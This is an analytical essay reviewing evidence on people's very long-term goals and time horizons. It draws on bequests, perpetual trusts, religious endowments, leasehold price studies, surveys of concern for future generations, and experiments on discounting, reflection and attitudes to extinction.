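Time spent thinking is an imperfect measure of what someone cares about. Someone may keep up a monthly gift to asteroid research without thinking about it for years, while someone who often daydreams about cities on Mars may never do anything to bring them closer. However, a goal that guided many of a person's decisions would probably come to mind now and then. People in the sample rarely thought more than fifty years ahead, which suggests that few of them had a very long-term goal of that kind.

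### Bequests

Bequests are hard to interpret because people can leave money behind without meaning to. Suppose a widow has $300,000 and spends $15,000 a year so that it will last twenty years. If she dies after twelve years, her children inherit $120,000, ignoring interest. She may have wanted them to have it, or she may only have been afraid of running out, and her estate would be the same size either way.

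Offering her an annuity would help separate these explanations. An annuity pays an income for life in exchange for a lump sum, so she could spend more each year without the risk of outliving her money. If she turned down a fairly priced one, she might want to leave something to her children. But she might also distrust the insurance company, or want cash in case she needed a nursing home.

Her will is better evidence of her intentions, but it shows only who she wants to receive whatever is left. She can leave everything to her children without giving up anything while she is alive. If she gave up a holiday every year so that they would inherit more, that would show she cared about what happened after her death.

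Even a deliberate bequest usually doesn't reflect a very long-term goal, because the person leaving it has their children and grandchildren in mind. A family fortune can last three hundred years without anyone in the family looking that far ahead, if ten generations of parents each want to provide for their own children.

### Trusts, foundations and religious endowments

Some founders try to control their money for much longer. English and American law traditionally prevented them from tying up property in a family trust for more than about 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. Many US states have since relaxed or abolished this limit, so a founder there can provide for descendants born centuries after her death.

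Perpetual trusts also have advantages that start much sooner. They can reduce the tax a family pays as wealth passes from one generation to the next, and protect an inheritance from a child's creditors or a divorce. A founder who wants this for her children and grandchildren may choose an endless trust because her lawyer recommends it and it costs no more. We could test whether she cares about later centuries by offering her two trusts that have the same advantages for the first hundred years, after which one has to close. If she would pay noticeably more for the one that continues, she has a very long-term goal. We can't tell how many founders would do so from the total amount of money in perpetual trusts.

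Charitable foundations raise a further difficulty, because how long a foundation lasts may be very different from how far ahead its founder is looking. One founder might spend her whole fortune in ten years on wiping out a disease. If she succeeds, people will benefit for as long as there are people. Another might set up a permanent scholarship because he wants his name on a building, and be just as happy if it lasted only as long as anyone remembered him. A list of permanent foundations would include his but not hers, even though her aim reaches further into the future.

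Founders and trustees also change their plans. Bill Gates, for example, decided in 2025 to close his foundation sooner than he had intended. Some foundations shrink without anyone deciding to close them. If a foundation gives away 5% of its assets each year and earns 3% after inflation, it will have about 13% of its original wealth left after a century.

Religious endowments often combine a very long horizon with self-interest. In Islamic law, the founder of a waqf permanently gives up a piece of property, such as a row of shops, and the income pays for a mosque, a school or a fountain, or supports the founder's descendants. There were also near-term reasons to found a waqf, since it could keep an estate from being divided among heirs or seized by a ruler. But if a merchant believes that he will earn religious merit after his death for as long as travellers drink from his fountain, he has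 a self-interested reason to want it running in five hundred years.

Medieval English donors had a similar aim when they paid for priests to pray for their souls for ever. The Crown closed these foundations, called chantries, in the sixteenth century, so the donors could not secure the prayers for nearly as long as they wanted.

### Forests, fisheries and nuclear waste

French forestry offers a clearer case of planning for later centuries. *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2014) discusses a treatise on forest cultivation that Vauban, Louis XIV's military engineer, wrote in the late 1600s. Vauban observed that people were cutting down French forests too fast. A replanted forest would take almost a hundred years to become productive and two hundred to become fully productive. He concluded that no private business could plan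 that far ahead, and that only the government and the church could and should do the planting.

Vauban added up the costs and benefits without discounting them, on the assumption that French society would still exist in two hundred years to enjoy the timber. His conclusion depends heavily on not discounting. At a discount rate of 3%, timber worth 1,000 livres in two hundred years is worth about 2.5 livres today, so planting it would make sense only if it cost less than that. A private owner could sell the half-grown trees instead of waiting two centuries, but if every buyer wanted a return of 3% a year, the first owner still couldn't afford to spend more than about 2.5 livres.

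Vauban's plan is hard to explain by near-term benefits, because the forest would produce so little for almost a century. The king might have enjoyed hunting among the young trees, but that would hardly have justified the expense. The plan shows what one adviser wanted two institutions to do, but it isn't evidence that many French people shared his goal.

A forest or fishery that people manage well for centuries is weaker evidence than Vauban's proposal, because moderately patient owners can behave almost like perfectly patient ones. Khan and Stinchcombe consider a planner who gives no weight to any limited stretch of time, however long, and cares only about what happens in the long run. If she runs a fishery, she will build up the stock until it allows the largest catch that can continue for ever. Suppose that when she leaves *e* tonnes of fish in the water after the year's catch, the stock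 grows by

0.2*e*(1 − *e*/100)

tonnes before the next one. She should leave 50 tonnes, which allows her to catch 5 tonnes every year.

An owner who discounts at 5% a year, and whose fishing costs nothing, would do best to leave 37.5 tonnes and catch about 4.7. His fishery could also last for ever, and a visitor might not notice the difference, even though he gives a catch a century from now less than 1% of the weight he gives this year's. The difference becomes obvious only at much higher discount rates. An owner who discounted at 20% or more would fish until nothing was left, because the stock could never grow fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

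Governments have to consider even longer periods than Vauban did when they dispose of nuclear waste, since used fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Several countries plan to bury it deep underground, under safety rules meant to protect people who will live that far in the future. Burial would also have much earlier benefits, such as saving the cost of guarding the fuel and making it harder to steal. Governments have a near-term reason to promise permanent safety too, because a town may otherwise refuse to have a burial site nearby.

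Other precautions are useful only to people in the distant future. American planners have worked on warning markers for people who may not understand any language now spoken. Such a marker does nothing for anyone who can read today's signs, so it is good evidence that somebody, though perhaps only a small committee, was trying to protect people thousands of years from now. Most taxpayers have never heard of the markers and did not choose to pay for them, though some writers treat public planning as evidence of what people in general value.

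### Leases that outlast their buyers

Some home buyers spend their own money on years of ownership more than a century away. In England and Wales, and in Singapore, a buyer can purchase a home as a freehold, which lasts for ever, or as a leasehold, which returns to the freeholder after a fixed term. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research paper *Estimates of Long-Term Yields from UK Housing Markets*, 97% of UK flats are leaseholds. A leaseholder pays almost the whole cost at the start and can then live in the flat, rent it out, or sell the remaining years.

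Suppose two identical flats are for sale in 2026, one as a freehold and the other with a hundred-year lease. They differ only in who will own them after 2126. If the freehold costs 10% more, its buyer must be paying the extra for the years after that.

In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) studied such differences using almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales from 2004 to 2013. They compared flats sold in the same small postcode area and the same month, and allowed for differences in size, age, condition and other features. To interpret the prices, they began with a model in which a flat's rent grows at a yearly rate *g* and buyers discount future rents at a rate *r*. A lease with *T* years left should then cost less than a freehold by the fraction

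e^(−(r − g)T)

They estimated that housing returned at least 6.5% a year and that rents grew by about 0.7%, so r − g is 5.8%. The table compares the actual price differences with the formula's results at 5.8% and 1.9%, using a lease length near the middle of each range.

| Years left on the lease | Actual price difference from a freehold | Formula at 5.8% | Formula at 1.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–99 | about 16% | 0.5% | 18% |
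| 100–124 | about 10% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 125–149 | about 8% | 0.04% | 7% |
| 150–300 | about 3% | practically none | 1.4% |
| 700 or more | none | none | none |

Buyers paid far more for the years after the first century than they would have if they had discounted distant rents at the rate of return on housing, which would have made those years worth almost nothing. A lower rate of 1.9%, net of rent growth, fits the prices much better. Adding back the 0.7% growth in rents gives a discount rate of 2.6%. Giglio and colleagues also examined about 380,000 sales in Singapore, where leases with 96 to 100 years left cost about 12% less than freeholds.

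Housing can earn high returns overall even if buyers discount distant rents at a low rate, as long as they discount near-term rents more steeply. Giglio and colleagues found that a discount rate that starts at about 13% a year and falls towards 1.4% for more distant rents would fit the evidence. This pattern resembles Nina's hyperbolic discounting, though they don't claim that individual buyers think this way.

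Tenants in London paid about the same rent for similar flats, however long the landlord's lease was. This suggests that the price differences didn't arise because flats with short leases were worse places to live. Flats with shorter leases also didn't take consistently longer to sell.

*Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026) casts more serious doubt on the result. It repeated the analysis with public records for the same places and years and found the same basic pattern, but the pattern disappeared after controlling for either the original length of each lease or the building each flat was in. Such checks had made little difference in the original study. If flats in the same building sell for the same price whether their leases have 90 years left or 140, buyers don't seem to put much value on the extra 50 years. The overall pattern could then come from differences between buildings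 with long leases and buildings with short ones.

Other estimates vary. *The Time Value of Housing* (2017) estimates a discount rate of about 3% for rents a century away, after subtracting rent growth, from older sales in central London. At a constant 3%, the years beyond the first century would account for about 5% of a freehold's value, compared with 15% at 1.9%. In Singapore, some economists have found that freeholds cost 3% to 5% more than 999-year leases, although Giglio and colleagues found no difference. If buyers paid that extra money for the years after the lease ended, they would be discounting at only about 0.3% a year, after subtracting rent growth. More likely, they just prefer the idea of owning a home outright.

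Even if the low discount rates are correct, they don't show that buyers care about the next century. Suppose Priya buys a flat in 2026 and expects to sell it in 2036. Its value to her depends on ten years of living there and the price she gets at the end. She will pay more for a 150-year lease than for a 100-year one, because in 2036 she will have 140 years left to sell instead of 90. Her buyer will make the same calculation about 2046. If every owner stays for ten years, the value of living in the flat in 2130 affects the price Priya pays through ten later sales. No owner has to care about anything that happens after she sells, and the last one buys the flat to live there in 2130.

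A better test would use buyers who could never sell the flat or leave it to anyone. If they still paid extra for the longer lease, they would have to care about the later years for some other reason.

Changes in the market also suggest that these prices reflect more than concern for the future. *Dynamics of the long term housing yield* (Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian, 2025) uses thousands of UK lease extensions of 90 years or more to estimate the long-term yield on housing, roughly r − g. The estimated yield stayed at around 5% until the Great Recession and then fell to 2.7% by 2024. At 5%, the years after the first century make up about 0.7% of a freehold's value, and at 2.7%, about 6.7%. Lower returns on other investments are a simpler explanation for this increase, since people's concern for the next century probably didn't grow tenfold in that time.

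### A rough estimate

Nobody has directly counted the people who act on very long-term goals, so any estimate relies on indirect evidence and a lot of guesswork. Perhaps one adult in a hundred in rich countries makes a noticeable sacrifice for something more than a century away, and would still make it even if it brought no benefits sooner. The true figure could easily be one in a thousand or one in twenty.

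The lower figure would be about right if most people who give to conservation, climate or religious causes are thinking of their own lifetimes and their grandchildren's. The higher figure would be right only if a fair number of these donors are also thinking of later centuries. For goals that guide daily life, a figure much above one in twenty seems unlikely given what people think about day to day, but that evidence comes from a young American sample and could easily miss a goal that someone acts on once a year.

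The estimate also depends on how we count religious believers. Someone who fasts and gives to the poor in the hope of eternal life makes sacrifices for something that, if she is right, will still matter to her in a million years. But she expects it to begin when she dies, probably within a few decades, and she may have no interest in what happens on Earth after that. The estimate of one in a hundred leaves out believers like her, but if they count, very long-term goals could be common in much of the world.

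## How far ahead people say the future matters

People say they care about a future much further away than the one their households plan for. For *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) surveyed two groups of 499 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They used quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation so that each group would resemble the country's population. One group gave their own views, and the other guessed the average American's.

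In the main task, participants judged how much moral concern the present generation and each of the next fifty deserved, placing each in the inner circle of concern, the outer circle, the fringes, or outside altogether. A generation meant everyone born in a 25-year period. Each participant's score was the generation at which their concern dropped to zero and stayed there. Someone who placed the twentieth generation at the fringes therefore got the same score as someone who placed it in the inner circle, provided neither had any concern for later generations.

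Participants also said how many future generations we should consider when making collective decisions, and how many generations elected officials should consider when making laws. They could give any number from 0 to 50.

| Question | Average answer | Standard deviation | Average guess about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at which moral concern runs out | 28.1 | 21.2 | 21.1 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 16.8 | 16.9 | 13.3 |
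| Generations to consider in legislation | 15.6 | 16.3 | 12.6 |

Twenty-eight generations is about 700 years, and the guess of 21 generations is about 525. But few people can have given answers close to the average. The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 21. That is close to the maximum of about 25 for a scale from 0 to 50 with an average of 28, which would require everyone to answer either 0 or 50. Many people's concern must have ended early, while many others' lasted through all or nearly all of the fifty generations.

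The median would show the typical answer better than the average does, because a few very large answers hardly affect it. Law and colleagues drew the medians on a chart but didn't state them. For the two questions about decisions, the standard deviation is about as large as the average. When answers can't go below zero, this usually means that most people gave numbers below the average and a minority gave much larger ones. The typical participant therefore probably wanted society to consider fewer than 17 generations.

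This also affects the gap between people's own views and their guesses about others. Law and colleagues conclude that Americans underestimate one another's concern. They treated the first group's averages as exact, but the gaps are too large to be chance even allowing for sampling error in both groups. But someone asked to guess the average American's answer may picture a typical American, and so guess the median. If the median for collective decisions was 12 or 13, the average guess of 13 was about right.

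People may also have overstated their own concern, in which case their guesses about others could be more realistic than their answers about themselves. Law and colleagues doubt that people were pretending to care in order to fit in, since people believe that others care less. But someone who wants to look good may try to seem more generous than average, which would produce the same gap. The survey also can't show whether people who care a great deal expect others to be like them, because nobody answered both for themselves and for others.

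If the gap is real, it could affect politics. Two of the researchers write in The Conversation that people who wrongly think their view is unusual may be less likely to speak up for it.

### When people can type any number

An earlier version of the two questions about decisions produced much lower averages. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, put each question to about 600 Americans and let them type any number. The averages were about 11 generations for collective decisions and 9 for legislation, compared with 17 and 16 in the 2026 survey. The later averages may be higher because participants also had a list of fifty generations to sort and an upper limit of 50, which could have made large numbers seem normal. The samples also differed, since the researchers didn't use quotas to make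 the earlier one match the US population.

Even the lower averages may be too high. When people can type any number, a few very large answers can raise the average a lot. If 98 people answer 7 and two answer 100, the average is 8.9, which is higher than almost everyone's answer. In the question about legislation, about 2% of participants typed 100 or more. The wording may also have raised the answers. Participants first read that protecting the world for future generations is "a universal value that most people share", which would have made it awkward to answer zero.

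In another of the 2025 studies, 528 people sorted the next fifty generations into the circles of concern, scored 3 for the inner circle, 1 for the fringes and 0 for outside. Excluding a minority with unusually strong concern for the distant future, the average score first fell below 1 at the eighth generation. Law and colleagues compare this with a principle often attributed to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy, that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation. But the match depends on the choice of 1 as the cutoff. Concern faded gradually, and the eighth generation still averaged 0.92, so a cutoff of 0.8 would have been crossed at a later generation.

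People also gave less to the future when they had a limited amount of concern to divide. In another study, participants divided 100 points of concern among the present generation and the next hundred generations. On average, they gave more than half of the points to the present generation.

### Equal concern for a million years

Some people say that they care about all future generations equally. Psychologists at Boston College looked for such people in eight studies with 6,866 participants. In the four studies that used the finished questionnaire, between 17% and 23% of participants qualified. One of the questionnaire's seven statements is that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on four sliders from 0 to 100, one each for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now.

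The researchers counted participants as impartial if their average score for every date met a threshold, which was about 79 in two of the studies and 75 in the other two. Someone whose agreement fell from 95 for the nearest date to 80 for the furthest would have passed. Law and colleagues describe a stricter rule for their 2025 studies, under which a participant has to score above 75 for the nearest date and at least as high for every later one.

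Under either rule, the equality is between people at different future dates. Participants didn't have to say what they would give up for people in the year 3000, or whether those people matter as much as people alive today. A participant could agree strongly with all seven statements for all four dates and still think that their neighbours matter more than future people.

Other answers suggest that many of the impartial group put the present first. In one of the eight studies, participants also placed various people in the circles of concern, scored from 0 to 3. The impartial group's average was 1.5 for future generations and 2.7 for people close to them, such as family members. In the 2025 study with fifty generations, the group's average for the last generation was 1.2, only slightly above the fringes. These participants cared more about the distant future than others did, but it would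 be misleading to say that a fifth of Americans give everyone equal weight whenever they live.

Syropoulos, Law and Young reported in *The case for longtermism* (2024) that about 25% of their participants endorsed longtermism. This isn't independent support for the 20% figure, because their questionnaire, the Longtermism Beliefs Scale, is much the same as the one behind that figure. It also has seven statements, the same four dates and a cut-off of 75. In *Caring for present and future generations alike* (2024), the same researchers acknowledge that the statements don't make anyone trade present welfare for future welfare, and that fewer people might score highly if the statements did.

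A looser question can produce a much larger figure. In one of the eight Boston College studies, 63 per cent of participants said they considered themselves longtermists after researchers gave them a short description of longtermism. Most of them had probably never heard the word, so their answers are better evidence of how attractive the description was than of any commitment they already had.

### Agreement before and after a price

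People agree less readily when helping the future requires them to give something up. In one survey, 403 college-educated Americans read an argument that future generations matter as much as the present one, that society neglects them, and that there are practical ways to help them. They then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
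| We should do more to help future generations | 6.0 |
| People in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today | 5.8 |
| There are meaningful ways of affecting things a thousand years from now | 5.4 |
| There are meaningful ways of affecting things a million years from now | 4.3 |
| I would accept taxes 5 percentage points higher that benefit only future generations | 4.3 |

Agreement with the tax, which was itself hypothetical, was barely above the neutral point of 4, and answers varied more than they did for the general statements. So many people who accepted that distant generations matter equally must have been unwilling to pay this much for them, or doubted that the money would do any good.

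The passage may partly explain the higher scores. Participants had just read that distant generations are "no less important than the current generation" when they were asked whether they agreed with almost the same sentence. No group answered without reading the passage, so we can't tell how much difference it made. One reader of the results also pointed out that people tend to agree with any positive-sounding statement, especially on subjects they haven't thought about before.

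Participants may also have been thinking of nearer benefits. When they explained how people could affect the world a thousand years from now, more than half mentioned climate change or other environmental issues. Someone who supports climate policy to benefit people in the year 3000 may also expect it to help her own children.

DM's *Longtermism summary* describes a small pilot study in which the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave people one argument for prioritising the present and one for prioritising the distant future. The first was that we have a special obligation to people who are alive and suffering now, and that it would be heartless to neglect them for people who don't exist yet. The second was that far more people may live in the distant future, so influencing how it goes is much more important than anything else. On average, participants supported the first argument,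 while their answers to the second centred on the midpoint of the scale.

This result suggests less public concern than the 403-person survey does, but the comparison was slightly unfair to the distant future. Few people would want to call themselves heartless, and someone can care a great deal about later centuries without thinking those centuries matter more than anything else. DM suspects that participants were unsure how to interpret the second argument, because otherwise most people who agreed with the first would have rejected it.

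The pilot also separated two reasons for not helping distant generations. Some questions were about whether people alive now matter more, and others about whether anyone can influence the distant future. Both attitudes helped predict people's policy preferences, such as whether they wanted the government to spend more on schools and hospitals or on reducing threats that may destroy humanity. A voter who prefers hospitals may care about the year 3000 as much as Ruth does but doubt that the government can improve it.

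### Preventing extinction

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing human extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources than it gets. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but participants thought the chance would have to be higher for preventing it to deserve the very highest priority.

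Like the taxpayer who supports asteroid defence, a 30-year-old who gives extinction a 5% chance this century may be thinking only of herself and her children. We would learn more about how far ahead she cares by asking her about an extinction that nobody she knows would live to see.

In another of their studies, *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare possible histories of humanity. People preferred a very long history with few people alive at a time, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter one with more people alive at once. They seem to want humanity to continue for its own sake, and not only so that more people can have good lives. This is better evidence of concern for the distant future, because no participant would benefit from the extra years. But participants didn't have to give up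 anything for this preference, so it may be closer to the retired teacher's hope than to a goal.

### Trading lives now for lives later

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) asked people in 3,000 American households to choose between saving lives at different dates. People gave much less weight to lives saved later. The median respondent considered saving one person today equivalent to saving 6 people in 25 years, or 45 people in 100 years.

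We can convert these answers into yearly discount rates with the formula for exponential discounting. If 6 lives in 25 years are worth one today, the rate is

ln 6 / 25 ≈ 7.2% a year

and for 45 lives in 100 years it is

ln 45 / 100 ≈ 3.8% a year

After the first 25 years, the rate falls further, to about 2.7%. The median respondent therefore discounts steeply at first and more gently later, as Nina did. In the choice between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two in a hundred years, these rates would give the one nearer victim about eleven times as much weight as the two later victims combined. Almost no one who discounted lives this way would have much reason to act for the sake of people in the year 3000.

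These rates may not measure how much people value future lives. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, gave 401 respondents different versions of a questionnaire and found that their apparent preference between generations depended heavily on the wording. Some versions led to steep discounting, but many revealed no preference for people alive today. He explains that the wording can affect whether respondents think about considerations such as uncertainty.

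Suppose Elena has to choose between a programme that saves 100 lives this year and one that saves 200 lives in fifty years. She chooses the first because she doubts that the second will survive several changes of government, and because doctors may have found a cure by then. Another researcher asks her how bad a death from pollution in fifty years is compared with one this year, and she says they are equally bad. Her answers are consistent because she doubted whether the later programme would save the lives, while the question about pollution assumes that both deaths happen.

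Cropper and colleagues' larger sample makes their estimate more precise but doesn't show what it measures. If many of their respondents reasoned like Elena, the ratio of 45 to 1 overstates how much less they value later lives. But the versions in which people treated all generations alike may understate the difference. It is uncomfortable to say that one person's death is less bad than another's, so people may avoid saying it even if they would always save the person alive today.

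The Boston College researchers found that the order of the questions affected people's answers. In one of their eight studies, about 900 people rated their agreement with the seven statements from 1 to 7 for generations living 100, 500, 1,000 and 10,000 years from now. The researchers varied which date came first. People's average rating for the first date they saw was between 6.0 and 6.1, whichever date it was. But those who saw 100 years first gave 10,000 years an average of only 5.5.

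People who thought only about the year 12,000 expressed as much concern as people who thought only about the next century. The distant date lost support when people could compare it with a nearer one. This may also have affected the 2026 survey, in which participants saw fifty generations together and could easily have felt that their concern ought to decrease with each later generation. Decisions about real money usually involve such comparisons, because money donated to the distant future could have helped someone now.

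### What people do with small sums

Few studies have checked whether people who express concern for distant generations will give up anything for them. In the last of the eight Boston College studies, participants could raise money for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports efforts to protect future generations. They had to pick out certain two-digit numbers from pages of 80 to 160 numbers. Each completed page earned the fund 10 to 30 cents, and participants couldn't keep any of the money. The impartial group completed 3.25 pages on average, and everyone else completed 2.08.

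People with high scores put more effort into a tedious task, which shows that the questionnaire measures something real. But the extra effort was small. They gave up a little time to do about one more page, worth at most about 35 cents to the fund. A person could do that much out of politeness to the researchers. Although about a fifth of participants counted as impartial, the result is compatible with the earlier guess that about one adult in a hundred makes a noticeable sacrifice for something more than a century away.

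Syropoulos and colleagues tested giving more directly, in an experiment with about 2,100 Americans. They told participants they might receive a $10 bonus and asked how much of it they would give to Trees for the Future, a charity described as protecting forests for future generations. Most participants had first done one of four short exercises meant to strengthen their sense of responsibility for people in the distant future. In one exercise, they imagined finding broken glass on a hiking trail and considered whether it mattered how soon someone would get hurt. In another, they wrote a letter to the present from the year 2500.

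All four exercises made people feel more responsible than people who did none of them, but only the broken-glass exercise increased donations. It raised them by about 45 cents, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 86 cents. People who felt more responsible tended to give more, but responsibility explained only about 3% of the variation in donations. People at the top of the responsibility scale tended to give one or two dollars more than those at the bottom.

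Even this link may overstate how much concern for the distant future affects giving. Participants answered the questions about responsibility just before deciding what to donate, and some may have given more to be consistent with their answers. New trees also benefit people within a few decades, so someone could donate without thinking about later centuries.

The broken-glass exercise had a larger effect on what people said. In one of the 2025 studies, Law and colleagues combined it with arguments that future people matter whenever they live and that we are responsible for making their lives better. They report that concern lasted about 1,000 years among people who did the exercise and 250 years among those who didn't. But the generation at which individuals' concern ran out rose by only about 0.4 standard deviations. If their answers were as spread out as those in the 2026 survey, that is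 about eight generations, or 200 years. The 750-year difference probably comes from averaging each group's concern for every generation and finding where the average falls to the fringes of concern. When concern fades as slowly as it did in these studies, raising it slightly for every generation can move that point by centuries.

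## What happens to time horizons when people reflect

The broken-glass exercise took only a few minutes and changed what people said about the future much more than what they donated. Researchers have also had people wait before choosing, picture their own futures, read about humanity's long-run prospects, speak for later generations and deliberate in groups. Most of these experiments involve delays of an hour to a few years. The ones about later centuries have mostly collected opinions, which didn't require people to give anything up.

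### A pause before choosing

Making people wait is about the simplest way to get them to reflect. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2016) offered 122 online workers $20 for a session of about three hours that included a dull job, counting the zeros in tables of ones and zeros. Each table took about a minute. Workers could finish the job by counting 40 tables in the first of two work hours, or leave some or all of it for the second. Delaying usually meant more work in total, and on the worst terms, a worker who put everything off had to count 60 tables.

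The experiment had four groups, which differed in when they read the terms and when they chose.

| What the workers did | Average tables in the first work hour |
|---|---|
| Read the terms, chose and started work | 30.4 |
| Read the terms, had a free hour, then chose and started work | 35.4 |
| Had a free hour, then read the terms, chose and started work | 29.1 |
| Read the terms and chose, had a free hour, then started work | 31.6 |

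Workers who had an hour to think about the terms did about five more tables early on than workers who chose at once, a difference of half a standard deviation. A free hour made no clear difference to workers who didn't yet know the terms. If people are impatient only when a reward is close, as hyperbolic discounting implies, they should choose more patiently when they decide in advance. But choosing an hour ahead had little effect, which suggests that hyperbolic discounting isn't the main explanation.

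In a laboratory version, 72 people did the same job without phones or conversation, and the pause led people to move about four tables into the first hour. People who had waited did no better on trick questions they hadn't seen beforehand. The pause seems to have made them think about this choice without making them more thoughtful in general.

Imas and colleagues also tested a waiting period in a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for a bag of flour, which gained another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could use the coupon straight away, 25% took the single bag at the first opportunity. When they had to wait a day before the coupon became valid, only 9% did. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with reflection, because customers with a valid coupon were already in the shop, whereas those who had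 to wait needed to come back whatever they chose.

A pause probably helps people get more of what they already want. Suppose a worker really thought that doing 60 tables in an hour's time was no worse than doing 40 now. If she discounted everything at that rate, she would give tomorrow's dinner less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of today's. Hardly anyone discounts that steeply, so a worker who chooses the 60 tables has more likely misjudged how the afternoon will go. Another choice supports this reading. When workers could do 40 tables in the first hour or only 35 in the second, those who had paused were, if anything, more willing to put off the work, though the difference could be chance.

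Imas and colleagues suggest that the pause reduces mistakes and may leave people's underlying discounting unchanged. Hume could have welcomed this sort of correction, which resembles telling Joan that her granddaughter will still be alive in 2101. That fact extends Joan's horizon only because she already loves her granddaughter. Imas and colleagues also warn against applying their results to longer periods.

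### Picturing one's own future

Psychologists have tested vividly imagining one's own future, which they call episodic future thinking, far more often than waiting. In a typical experiment, some participants picture a particular event in their future, such as a friend's wedding next June, and others do a different task. Everyone then chooses between rewards like €5 now and €10 in two months.

Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 48 articles with 3,882 participants. Most dealt with money, and some with choices about food, alcohol or smoking. Episodic future thinking made people more patient by 0.44 standard deviations on average, and the true average is probably between 0.33 and 0.55. If patience follows a bell curve, the average person who did the exercise was more patient than about two-thirds of those who didn't. Results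 vary a lot between experiments, and *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* (2022), which covers 47 studies, also describes the earlier results as inconsistent.

Participants may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to find and tried to oblige. To check for this, Rösch and colleagues rated how easily participants could have guessed each study's purpose. The effect was larger in the studies where the purpose was hardest to guess (0.53) than in those where it was easiest (0.38), so guessing is unlikely to explain the effect.

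The content of the imagined event matters more. Pleasant events had an effect of 0.52. Neutral events had an effect of 0.18, which could be chance. Unpleasant events made people slightly less patient, though few studies used them and the estimate is very uncertain. This makes the exercise look less like impartial reflection, because someone who thinks clearly about the next ten years will picture unpleasant events too, and the experiments mostly leave them out.

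However, some of the effect may come from seeing the options more accurately. The effect was 0.71 when participants imagined what they would do with the later reward, and 0.39 when they imagined something unrelated. A student who pictures a train journey the extra money would pay for learns something about what she is choosing, much as the workers did during their free hour.

But unrelated events still had an effect, so a better view of the reward can't be the whole explanation. O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018), in *Mix and Match*, asked 160 people to imagine future events or recall recent ones. The events were as far away in time as the rewards in the later choices for some people but not for others. Thinking about the future reduced discounting whether or not the distances matched. Recalling the past is a less reliable way to make people patient. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024),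 in *A fragile effect*, had people remember episodes from their own lives in three experiments. In the first, the memories reduced discounting on one common measure but not another, and in the second they worked no better than counting. Thinking about the future therefore seems to account for some of the effect by itself.

Research on amnesia also suggests that people's ordinary patience doesn't depend on vividly imagining the future. Rösch and colleagues describe patients with damage to brain regions that support memory, who can barely imagine specific future events. They discount delayed rewards no more steeply than other people, but they don't become more patient when an experimenter asks them to imagine something first. The extra patience people show right after picturing a holiday may therefore be a temporary addition to their usual time preferences.

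Few of these experiments go far beyond the near future. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, based on interviews with 150 British adults. Some imagined their lives over the next 10 to 20 years, while others recalled recent events. The interviewers then measured how much less people valued later years of life than earlier ones. Most people in both groups gave the later years less weight, and imagining the future made no significant difference. If the groups were about equal in size, the study had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting an effect as large as Rösch and colleagues' average. The result is therefore some evidence, but not strong evidence, that imagining the future reduces discounting less for years of life than for small rewards.

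Even if imagining the future had a large and permanent effect, most horizons would still be short. At a discount rate of 33% a year, the adult average cited earlier, an outcome's weight falls to 10% after about seven years. If imagining halved the rate for good, the fall would take about fourteen years. The rate would have to drop to 2.3%, a fourteenth of its starting value, for an outcome a century away to keep 10% of its weight.

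The exercise also concerns the participant's own life. A woman who pictures herself at seventy has a stronger reason to save, but she still lacks a reason to care about people who will live after she dies. If she tried to imagine one of them, she would have to invent nearly everything about that person, so she could make the year 2400 as appealing or as dreary as she liked.

### Spelling out what extinction would mean

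Experiments about humanity's distant future use described scenarios. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would prevent all later generations from existing.

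Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They used a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

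Different participants saw different versions. One version replaced people with zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In a third, participants were told to remember the long-term consequences, and that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members but would have no future if everyone died. In the most optimistic version, the survivors' descendants were guaranteed to live for a very long time without war, crime or sadness.

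| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not tested |
| Reminder of the long run | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not tested |
| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) |

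(Among people who already considered reducing such risks the most important cause, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the plain version and 95% in the optimistic one.)

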